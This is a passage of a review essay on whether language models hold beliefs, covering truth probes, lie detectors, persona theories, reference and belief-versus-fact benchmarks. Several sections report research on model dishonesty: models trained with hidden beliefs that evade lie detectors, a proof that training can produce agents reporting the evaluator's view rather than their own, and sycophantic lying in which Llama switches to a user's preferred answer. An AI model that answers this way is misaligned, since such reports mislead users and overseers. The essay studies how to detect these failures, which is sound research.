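Accuracy requires the representation to be right about most of the claims the model should know. A direction that separates long sentences from short ones fails, because it puts truths and falsehoods on both sides. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since a developer could train a model on falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's successes better than reasonable ones. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially written data, which would include a model trained to treat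 Holmes as a real Londoner.

Coherence requires the readings for different sentences to be consistent. If "Paris is in France" is read as true, "Paris is not in France" should be read as false, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A representation that responds mainly to "Paris" and "France" appearing together would fail, because both sentences about Paris would be read as true.

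Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work for every subject. Suppose true statements about cities lie in one direction and true statements about numbers lie in the opposite direction. Each reading could be accurate on its own subject, but a researcher could not apply either to a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this criterion as pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth.

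Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to explain how a representation could fail this test. Probes identified from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from the moves encoded in the activations, even if the model had never done so. The Othello-GPT researchers ruled this out by editing the activations that seemed to represent the board and finding that the model's predicted moves changed to match.

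It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the belief. But a model whose goal was to get its user wet would use the same belief to recommend the apple, so researchers cannot predict the effect of changing a belief without knowing what else drives the model's behavior.

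The criteria alone do not distinguish what a model believes from what it represents as true within a frame, such as a story. When a model continues a detective story, its representation of what is true in that story could be coherent, work across subjects and guide every sentence. Testing for accuracy would reveal the difference only if the test included claims that are true in the story but false in the real world, or vice versa.

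### Truth, common opinion and what a speaker would say

Tests of accuracy need claims that researchers are sure about and that the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, among such claims, the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept, that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. They are also the ones that most speakers would say. In the table, Anna is again someone who mistakes the Holmes stories for biography.

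| Sentence | True of the world | Commonly said | Anna would say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iron is a gas | No | No | No |
| Holmes lived in Baker Street | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holmes existed | No | No | Yes |

If the three properties agree on all the settled facts like those about Paris and iron, a probe trained on thousands of these facts could have learned any of the three. The two sentences about Holmes help show which one it learned, because the correct pair of answers is different for each property.

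A probe that tracks whether claims are true of the world might still not detect belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the possibility that models only accept claims, in a sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defense lawyer can accept that a client is innocent and argue from that premise throughout a trial without believing it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behavior in many settings. This is a good objection to existing probe datasets, but researchers could also run probes in those settings and see whether the readings shift with the stakes.

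Some early probes failed in a simpler way, by misclassifying negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained "not". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not prevent this. Later researchers largely fixed the problem. Friedman and Duede cite Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

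Levinstein and Herrmann also found that rephrasing sentences with negations upset the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. That method has a deeper problem, which shows up in the quantity it minimises. For each question, let p be the probability the probe gives to the version answered "Yes" and q the probability it gives to the version answered "No". The method looks for a direction that makes this as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

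(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises giving each version a probability of one half. The total is zero when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet this standard as well as knowledge can. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when a question mentions Paris, and do the reverse when it does not. Every question would then score zero, although the probe would have detected only whether the question mentions Paris.

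The proof shows that a perfect score is not evidence of knowledge, but not that the method will pick a useless feature in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found settings in their experiments where the method picked out another prominent feature of the activations instead of knowledge. They expect later methods that work without labels to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. Labels would rule out the Paris feature, but labels on settled facts would still not separate the columns of the table.

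Newer lie detectors still leave doubt about what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, but it had an advantage because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes also fail when a model plays a persona with false beliefs.

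### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

Developers might not need probes if they could train a model to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which lists variables, such as rainfall and sunshine, and describes how they influence one another. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who repeats a reliable linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful.

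Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer marks its answers and makes no mistakes during training. The agent could earn full marks by reporting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies give the same answers on all the training code, so the engineer's marks are the same for either one. The policies differ only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

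The theorem generalises this example. If the training method does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, and the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, then training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of one that answers honestly. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answer, even where it believes something else.

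The common-opinion problem arises in training as well as in probing. When the evaluator is always right in training, the theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely, and it does not cover training methods that favor honest agents. It also applies only to feedback on behavior, so feedback based on activations might or might not do better.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent has beliefs, that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, and that each question is about one of those variables. This excludes questions that use empty terms. For example, "How fast is the earth moving through the aether?" corresponds to no variable in a modern physicist's model of the world, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer to such a question would be.

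### Who the believer would be

The same network can write as Dr Watson, a flat-earther or a helpful assistant, sometimes for different users at the same time. If there is a belief here, it could belong to the network, the persona or the particular conversation.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we describe a chatbot as playing a role. We can then talk about what the character believes, much as we do with characters in a novel. On this view, "the assistant believes that Holmes never existed" resembles "Watson believes that Holmes is dead", which can be true in a story even though Watson doesn't exist.

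Many readers took Shanahan's earlier paper to argue that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that he had meant to make a point about how people should use the word "belief". He wrote that the word was originally used to describe creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can go and look, while a simple chatbot can talk about the pot but cannot check it. The word fits better as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a body. By this standard, an agent that runs a program to see whether it works is a better candidate for belief than the chatbots of 2022.

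Researchers at Anthropic have developed a related idea, the persona selection model. On this view, a network learns to simulate many characters when it first trains on text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. We should therefore predict what a chat model will do by asking what this character would do. If that is right, a chat model's statement that Holmes never existed is good evidence of the assistant's commitments, but weaker evidence of what the network would encode while writing as Watson.

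The philosopher David Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. He has also suggested saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behavior as showing that belief, whether or not the system has a mind. On his account, the best candidate for what a user is talking to is closer to the individual conversation than to the network, which may be running many conversations that contradict one another.

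Quasi-belief is a cautious version of interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and then rewrites one function behaves as if it believes the fault is in that function, so an interpretationist can attribute that belief to it without using a probe.

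The main difficulty in attributing stable beliefs to a model is that a small change in a prompt can make it behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that there might be one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that does not always say what it believes. The model's activations could help decide between these possibilities. If the model is telling different users what they want to hear, its encoding of the disputed claim should stay the same while its answers change.

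Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case where it matters whether beliefs belong to the conversation or to the network. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they gave it an obviously dramatic role, such as a secret service agent lying to the President, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They suggest that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. Gemini was then honestly mistaken if beliefs belong to the conversation, but if they belong to the network, it may have been saying something it encoded as false.

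Smith and colleagues doubted that Gemini was simply following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. But an instruction to pretend gives a model more reason to stop when someone asks for the truth, so following instructions could explain both results.

### Whether a model's words refer

To believe something about Paris, a language model must be able to refer to Paris, and some critics doubt that a system trained only on text can connect its words to anything outside the text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with the idea, familiar from Kripke, that a name gets its reference from its history of use. In their example, Lucy picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never had any contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him because she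 belongs to a community that uses the name for him. On their view, whether a model's words refer therefore depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community, not on whether it has seen the things it writes about.

If a language model belongs to our linguistic community, then "Paris" in its output refers to Paris, and "Holmes" refers to no one, just as when we use these names. But the history of each name would produce this difference even if the model's activations for the two names were exactly alike. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument could therefore establish that a model's words refer without showing that the model distinguishes names that refer from names that do not.

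*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Lucy's ignorance about Peano therefore does not show that she can refer to him without intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen still need to argue either that models have intentions or that models can refer without them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a machine's words could refer without the machine intending it. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it derives its reference from the original. They argue that even a language model's new sentences can be meaningful in the same derivative way, because the words come from human writing and the model combines them in a way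 that depends on that writing being intelligible.

This explanation does not easily account for names that the model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 had no earlier reference to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that is harder for the explanation, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names parts that did not exist until it drew them.

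The reference might still come from a person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, the people who built it, the person who wrote the prompt and the reader. They argue against the prompt-writer, for example, on the grounds that "Marion Starlight" would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt. They find the reader more promising, but if the reader's intentions fixed the reference, it would be hard to explain why a sentence traced in sand by the wind means nothing, even when a reader easily understands it. They think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

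Much of this argument depends on intuitions about unusual cases. Someone who thinks of models as libraries could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody when no person wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could deny only that invented names refer, but they consider it a drawback to treat text that seems meaningful as meaningless.

A model could have beliefs even if its words do not refer. Goldstein and Levinstein compare it to a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs. A model's activations might similarly represent the world even if its output did not. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the activations, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model.

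If the activations did not refer either, "Paris" and "Holmes" would both be empty names for the model, and it could have no beliefs about Paris. It might still treat the two names differently, for instance by giving directions to Paris but declining to look for Holmes's grave. Researchers could study that difference, and users could benefit from it, without knowing whether either name refers to anything when the model uses it.

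## Questioning models about belief, fact and fiction

Asking a model questions is the easiest way to check whether it separates what a claim means from whether it is true. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that iron is a gas", and then asks, "Do I believe that iron is a gas?" The correct answer is yes, because the question is about the user, not iron. A model that answers no has replaced the user's view of iron with its own.

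### Acknowledging a user's false belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with questions that separate fact, belief and knowledge. It uses 1,000 sentences on ten subjects in 13 kinds of question. Half the sentences are facts, and half are falsehoods made by changing a key detail. For example, a model should answer no to "Is it true that iron is a gas?" Mary can still believe that iron is a gas, but she can't know it, because knowledge requires truth.

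The journal version appeared in November 2025 and covered 24 models, from GPT-3.5 to early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards judged true and false sentences correctly about 91 per cent of the time, but they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. Older models were 38.6 per cent less likely to do so, which means the newer models were only slightly better.

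The averages combine very different results from individual models. Dolan (2025) reported in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on users' true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, acknowledged 94.2 per cent of false beliefs.

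Newer models acknowledged 95 per cent of false beliefs when the believer was a third person, such as Mary, but 62.6 per cent when the user stated the belief in the first person. Most of these models can therefore report a belief that they would reject, as a de dicto report requires. They may do so less reliably for users because developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes.

Adding the word "really" also made a difference. When the question was "Do I really believe that…?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs dropped to 63.6 per cent. Dolan takes this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but it is weaker evidence of confusion than the drop on the plain question. People also use "really" to ask whether a belief is sincere, and one sentence from the user gives little evidence about that, so "Undeterminable", one of the three answers on offer, is a defensible choice. The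 models' answers about "know" are harder to defend, because they rarely reflected the contradiction in claiming to know something false.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School told Science Media Centre Spain that the models were confusing attributing a belief with verifying a fact. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested that explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They put the first-person question to ten models with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series from 2026, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", models did better on true claims than on false ones by an average of 28 percentage points. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where models did 14 points better on false claims. A model that is checking facts would produce this reversal, because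 it would more readily confirm that the user doubts a claim when the claim is false.

The models' written reasoning fits the same explanation. In one test sentence, the user supposed that the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question asked whether the statement was true, pointed out that the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. In about 43 per cent of a sample of 9,000 answers, the models checked the claim this way. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1 per cent of the time, while the other answers were right 75.8 per cent of the time.

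To see whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added a reminder that the model's job was "not fact checking" but answering a question about the user's stated belief. Average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling models that they must check facts lowered accuracy to 37.2 per cent. The table shows results for "I believe" in four of the models.

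| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Qwen 3.5 is the newest series in the table and has the worst score, so newer models are not consistently better at this task. The improvement with the reminder suggests that these models can do the task, but the correct answer to every question about the user's belief was "Yes", so anything that made a model more agreeable would also have raised its score. Nguyen and Salim did not test questions whose correct answer is "No" and leave them to later work.

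They did control for agreeableness in another experiment, which reduced how much a model drew on the words of the claim while writing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy barely changed, from 83 to 80 per cent, when it was asked "Is it true that…?" about false claims, where the correct answer was "No". None of the other nine models improved by more than about a point.

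Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest commercial models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for some of these on a different test, in which a model must work out what each person in a conversation believes and who has which information. The strictest score requires correct answers to every variant of a question. GPT-4 had the best result in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 later scored 67.4, and people score 87.5. Models have become much better at following who believes what, but they still answer some variants of a question correctly and others incorrectly, even though all of them need the same reasoning.

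### Two older tests

Keeping a belief separate from the facts also means keeping it in the believer's own terms. Lois Lane, like Ralph in Quine's story, mistakes one man for two, so she can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) looked for this distinction in two models that are now very old, OpenAI's GPT-2-XL and Google's BERT-large. They trained a probe on the models' representations of whole sentences rather than asking the models questions.

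Wu and colleagues made sentence pairs by replacing a name with a description of the same person or thing. Changing "He speaks Lao" to "He speaks the official language of Laos" gives an equivalent claim. They labelled the change from "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" to "She wants to meet the first person in space" as not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space. The probe separated such pairs perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs like "want". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one half. Because the verbs were now the same in every case, the probe had to detect which half had changed. Its accuracy dropped to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, about the same as guessing.

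This is good evidence that the probe had learned to spot verbs, but weaker evidence about the models, because a different probe might have found the information. The labels are also debatable, because "She wants to meet the first person in space" also has a de re reading, which makes the two sentences equivalent. The probes mostly erred by classifying pairs as equivalent, and Wu and colleagues concede that people without training would probably do the same.

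*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024), the comparable early test for fiction, argues that a model needs a stable picture of the world before it can alter that picture to make a story. Khatun and Brown gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fiction, and asked about them in several wordings. One wording was "Is this true?" and another was "Is this true in the real world?" In two others, the user said they believed the statement was true, or false, and asked whether they were right. Khatun and Brown read the replies themselves because automatic methods of sorting them into yes and no proved unreliable.

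Only GPT-4 Turbo and a much smaller open model, zephyr-7b-alpha, were reasonably consistent. Mistral-7B denied that computer companies deliberately release faulty programs to sell upgrades. But when the user said they believed the claim was false, it told them they were correct and then explained that the practice is common. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user, even when this meant endorsing contradictory claims.

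These contradictions are real failures, but the test has a flaw when applied to fiction. It counts a model as inconsistent if it answers "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" differently. A competent reader may well do that for "Holmes lived in Baker Street". The test could therefore penalise a model for separating what is true in a story from what is true in the real world, a distinction that fiction writers need.

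Khatun and Brown also asked four models to write short stories in which a given statement was true. When the statement was fictional, every story had a character discover that it was true. Unicorns, for instance, did not exist until somebody went deep into the jungle and found one. No model wrote about a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown took this as a sign that the models had no worldview to alter. It could equally mean that the models' assumptions about the real world were too rigid, so they could make a false premise true only through a discovery. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

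### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, although both halves could be true. In Brandom's terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment to the claim that it is raining and then disowns it. If the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet, they make no such commitment, and the absurdity disappears. The sentence can therefore be used to test whether a model distinguishes words that someone asserts from the same words presented without being asserted.

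Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox in *Assertion and Belief*, including the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 series and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They made three sentences from each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". One added "but I don't believe that", which produces Moore's paradox. Another added "but that's okay", which makes an ordinary sentence, and the third added "but it isn't", which makes a contradiction. The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said each sentence. Overall, they accepted the ordinary sentence most often, the contradiction least often and Moore's sentence in between, as people do.

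In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from her worksheet and add a comment. She reads, "The side gate is closed", and adds, "but I don't believe that." This setting raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 points when they did not. Acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so the classroom did not simply make the models more lenient. Zheng and colleagues also had Robin say, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." This should still sound absurd because she is not reading. Acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models evidently responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

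The models might have reached these answers by working out what Robin would say in each situation. A listener who reasons in this way hears a sentence and asks which situations would have led the speaker to say it:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Robin is equally likely to be reading from a worksheet or standing on a glass walkway. Inspections have shown that the walkway is safe, but she believes it is about to give way. If she would say Moore's sentence 20 per cent of the time when reading and never on the walkway, a listener who hears her say it should conclude that she is reading.

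Zheng and colleagues described 12 such situations and tested each model on both halves of this reasoning. In the speaker's role, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In the listener's role, it was told what Robin had said and rated how likely each situation was. The two sets of answers often disagreed. As speakers, Claude Haiku, the Gemma models and all but the smallest Qwen model ruled out Robin saying Moore's sentence on the walkway and predicted that Robin would call the walkway unsafe. These answers suggest an assumption that people assert what they believe, even against their own evidence. As listeners, the same models treated Moore's sentence as something Robin might well say there.

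Reasoning increased the disagreement between the models' answers about Robin and their answers as listeners. Zheng and colleagues took the situations in which a model answered that Robin would not use the sentence, and calculated how often the same model, as listener, still answered that the situation was possible. Across the four model families, this share ranged from 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning and from 27 to 58 per cent with it.

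Part of this mismatch could come from the cut-off used in the comparison. A sentence counted as one Robin would not say if its probability was clearly below a cut-off of between 4 and 15 per cent, depending on the model. For example, a model might put the probability that Robin says Moore's sentence at 3 per cent on the walkway and 1 per cent in each of the other 11 situations. If all 12 situations are equally common, a perfect listener who hears the sentence should think the walkway three times as likely as any other situation. The comparison could still count this as a mismatch, because 3 per cent is below every cut-off.

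To find out what the models were doing instead, Zheng and colleagues had another model sort the steps in 1,741 pieces of written reasoning. When Robin asserted the sentence with no further context, 70 per cent of the pieces applied a general rule and rejected the sentence, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, models mostly accepted it by reinterpreting it, for example by treating the first half as a report of what Robin's notes said. None of the types of step went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Claude Haiku invoked the rule every time in the walkway case, and rejected the sentence on that basis in about half of its answers.

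Zheng and colleagues infer that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces its answer. The two possibilities are also closer than their conclusion suggests, because "sincere assertion implies belief" is itself a claim about speakers. A model that applies it to Robin is reasoning about her to some extent, though it takes little account of her circumstances.

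### Predicting choices from stated beliefs

These tests all concern how models talk about belief, but commitment, as defined earlier, also requires a claim to guide action. Smolin and Wilder (2026) began to test this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether the probabilities models state predict their choices. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

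The researchers collected 16 answers for each case. Three were probability estimates and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Many of the decisions came in sets of three that differed only in wording. A model might be told to act if the probability is above 20 per cent, be told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or be offered a bet that wins four points if the event occurs and loses one if it does not. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should act above 20 per cent in all three.

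Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. Their assumption about how belief leads to action can be written in terms of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

odds of acting = (odds of the believed probability ÷ odds of the threshold)^β

The exponent β measures how sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. With a threshold of 20 per cent and β = 4, a model that puts the probability of disease at 10 per cent orders the test about 4 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent it orders the test half the time, and at one third it does so about 94 per cent of the time.

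Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate each degree of belief, then used those estimates to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking one of the best models for a single probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all its other answers. The predictions also held for wordings and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their formula.

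Weaker models were much less predictable. Their tendency to act rose only loosely with their degree of belief, and they chose differently when the same decision was worded differently. Many needed a higher probability before they would act if the decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder examined three models for such effects and found them largely absent in the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra. They describe the weaker models as "early", but they ranked models by a general index of capability, not by release date.

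Another experiment bears on whether beliefs belong to the network or to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability at the end of each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same network can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient, although the beliefs in one still help to predict those in the other.

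Critics of the view that models have beliefs can also point to research, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), in which models' reported degrees of belief broke basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people's do too, and that a degree of belief should be judged by whether it predicts behavior. That is a reasonable standard for belief in general, but like Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, it does not separate belief from truth in a frame. "Player 3 is the werewolf" can be true in the game, although no player is a werewolf in reality. The strong models' choices were coherent in the game as well as in the medical cases.

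The decisions were also written answers to questions that stated what the model had to decide. A model could say that Holmes never existed, put the probability that he did at 1 per cent and refuse every bet on it. It might still list him as a resident when compiling a history of Baker Street from a folder of mixed documents, because nothing in that task raised the question of whether he was real.

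## Probes on single statements: true, false, fictional and impossible

Researchers can also study how models separate fact from fiction without asking them questions, by training probes on the activations for single statements. How researchers label fiction affects what a probe can show. Ying and colleagues labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, because it is true in *The Lord of the Rings*. Other researchers have labelled similar sentences as neither true nor false, because they describe things that do not exist. If both kinds of probe work, a model's activations may carry information about both truth in a story and real-world truth.

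### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements of each of four kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical and fictional. Half were true and half were false. The false fictional statements contradicted the story, for instance by giving Captain America's real name as Tony Stark instead of Steve Rogers. In a fifth set, adapted from an older dataset, each item described an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, and the assistant then called the action wrong or not wrong.

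Probes trained on any one of the five kinds also worked on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Probes trained only on facts about the real world could therefore generally rank "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly". This is good evidence that Llama 3.3 70B encodes truth in a story in much the same way as it encodes ordinary facts.

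The AUROC on the fictional set compares fictional statements only with one another, so a high value is not evidence that Llama takes Peter Pan to be real. Suppose a probe gives real truths a score of 6, "Peter Pan can fly" a score of 2 and "Peter Pan cannot fly" a score of −1. It gets a perfect AUROC on fiction because it ranks the two fictional statements correctly, even though it also separates fiction from fact. The prompt may also have blurred the difference between fiction and fact. Every statement except the ethical ones appeared as the assistant's answer to "Please tell me a fact", which could lead the model to process "Peter Pan can fly" as the answer to a quiz question.

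Probes trained on plain statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. To collect examples of it, Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the answer the user believed was right. Llama switched to the user's answer 8.5 per cent of the time. The probes could hardly tell these switches from cases where the user favoured Llama's original answer.

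The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements counted as honest in this test, because the user had asked for them. A probe that tracked real-world truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would have scored near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they don't reliably track either one once a prompt sets up a frame.

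Chat training seems to partly explain why the probes fail on sycophancy. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only after the researchers changed a setting of the probe. The form of the text may also matter, because a sycophantic answer such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" can't be checked without the question.

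### Why some probes transfer and others do not

To explain these results, Ying and colleagues compared the directions that the probes had learned. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. It gives all 8,192 dimensions equal weight, although Llama's activations for these statements vary mainly along fewer than 100. The researchers therefore used a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. For probe directions a and b, it is:

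similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test statements' activations, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and the probes are a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 4) ÷ 5, or −0.6, which suggests that the probes disagree. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 4) ÷ (100 + 4), or 0.92, because they differ only in the sign they give the second number, which varies much less than the first.

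The weighted similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56 per cent. The higher figure is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the two was trained on the same kind of statement and ranked the test statements almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlated with it would usually rank them well too. The measure does show that ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look unrelated when they score statements similarly.

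When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of statement and lie together, it did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. A single direction can separate honest from dishonest text across all of them, but the model might not use that direction. If factual truth and sycophancy lay along different axes, a diagonal between them would separate honest from dishonest text in both cases while only combining two unrelated signals. The researchers suggest this explanation because steering along the general direction made answers slightly worse.

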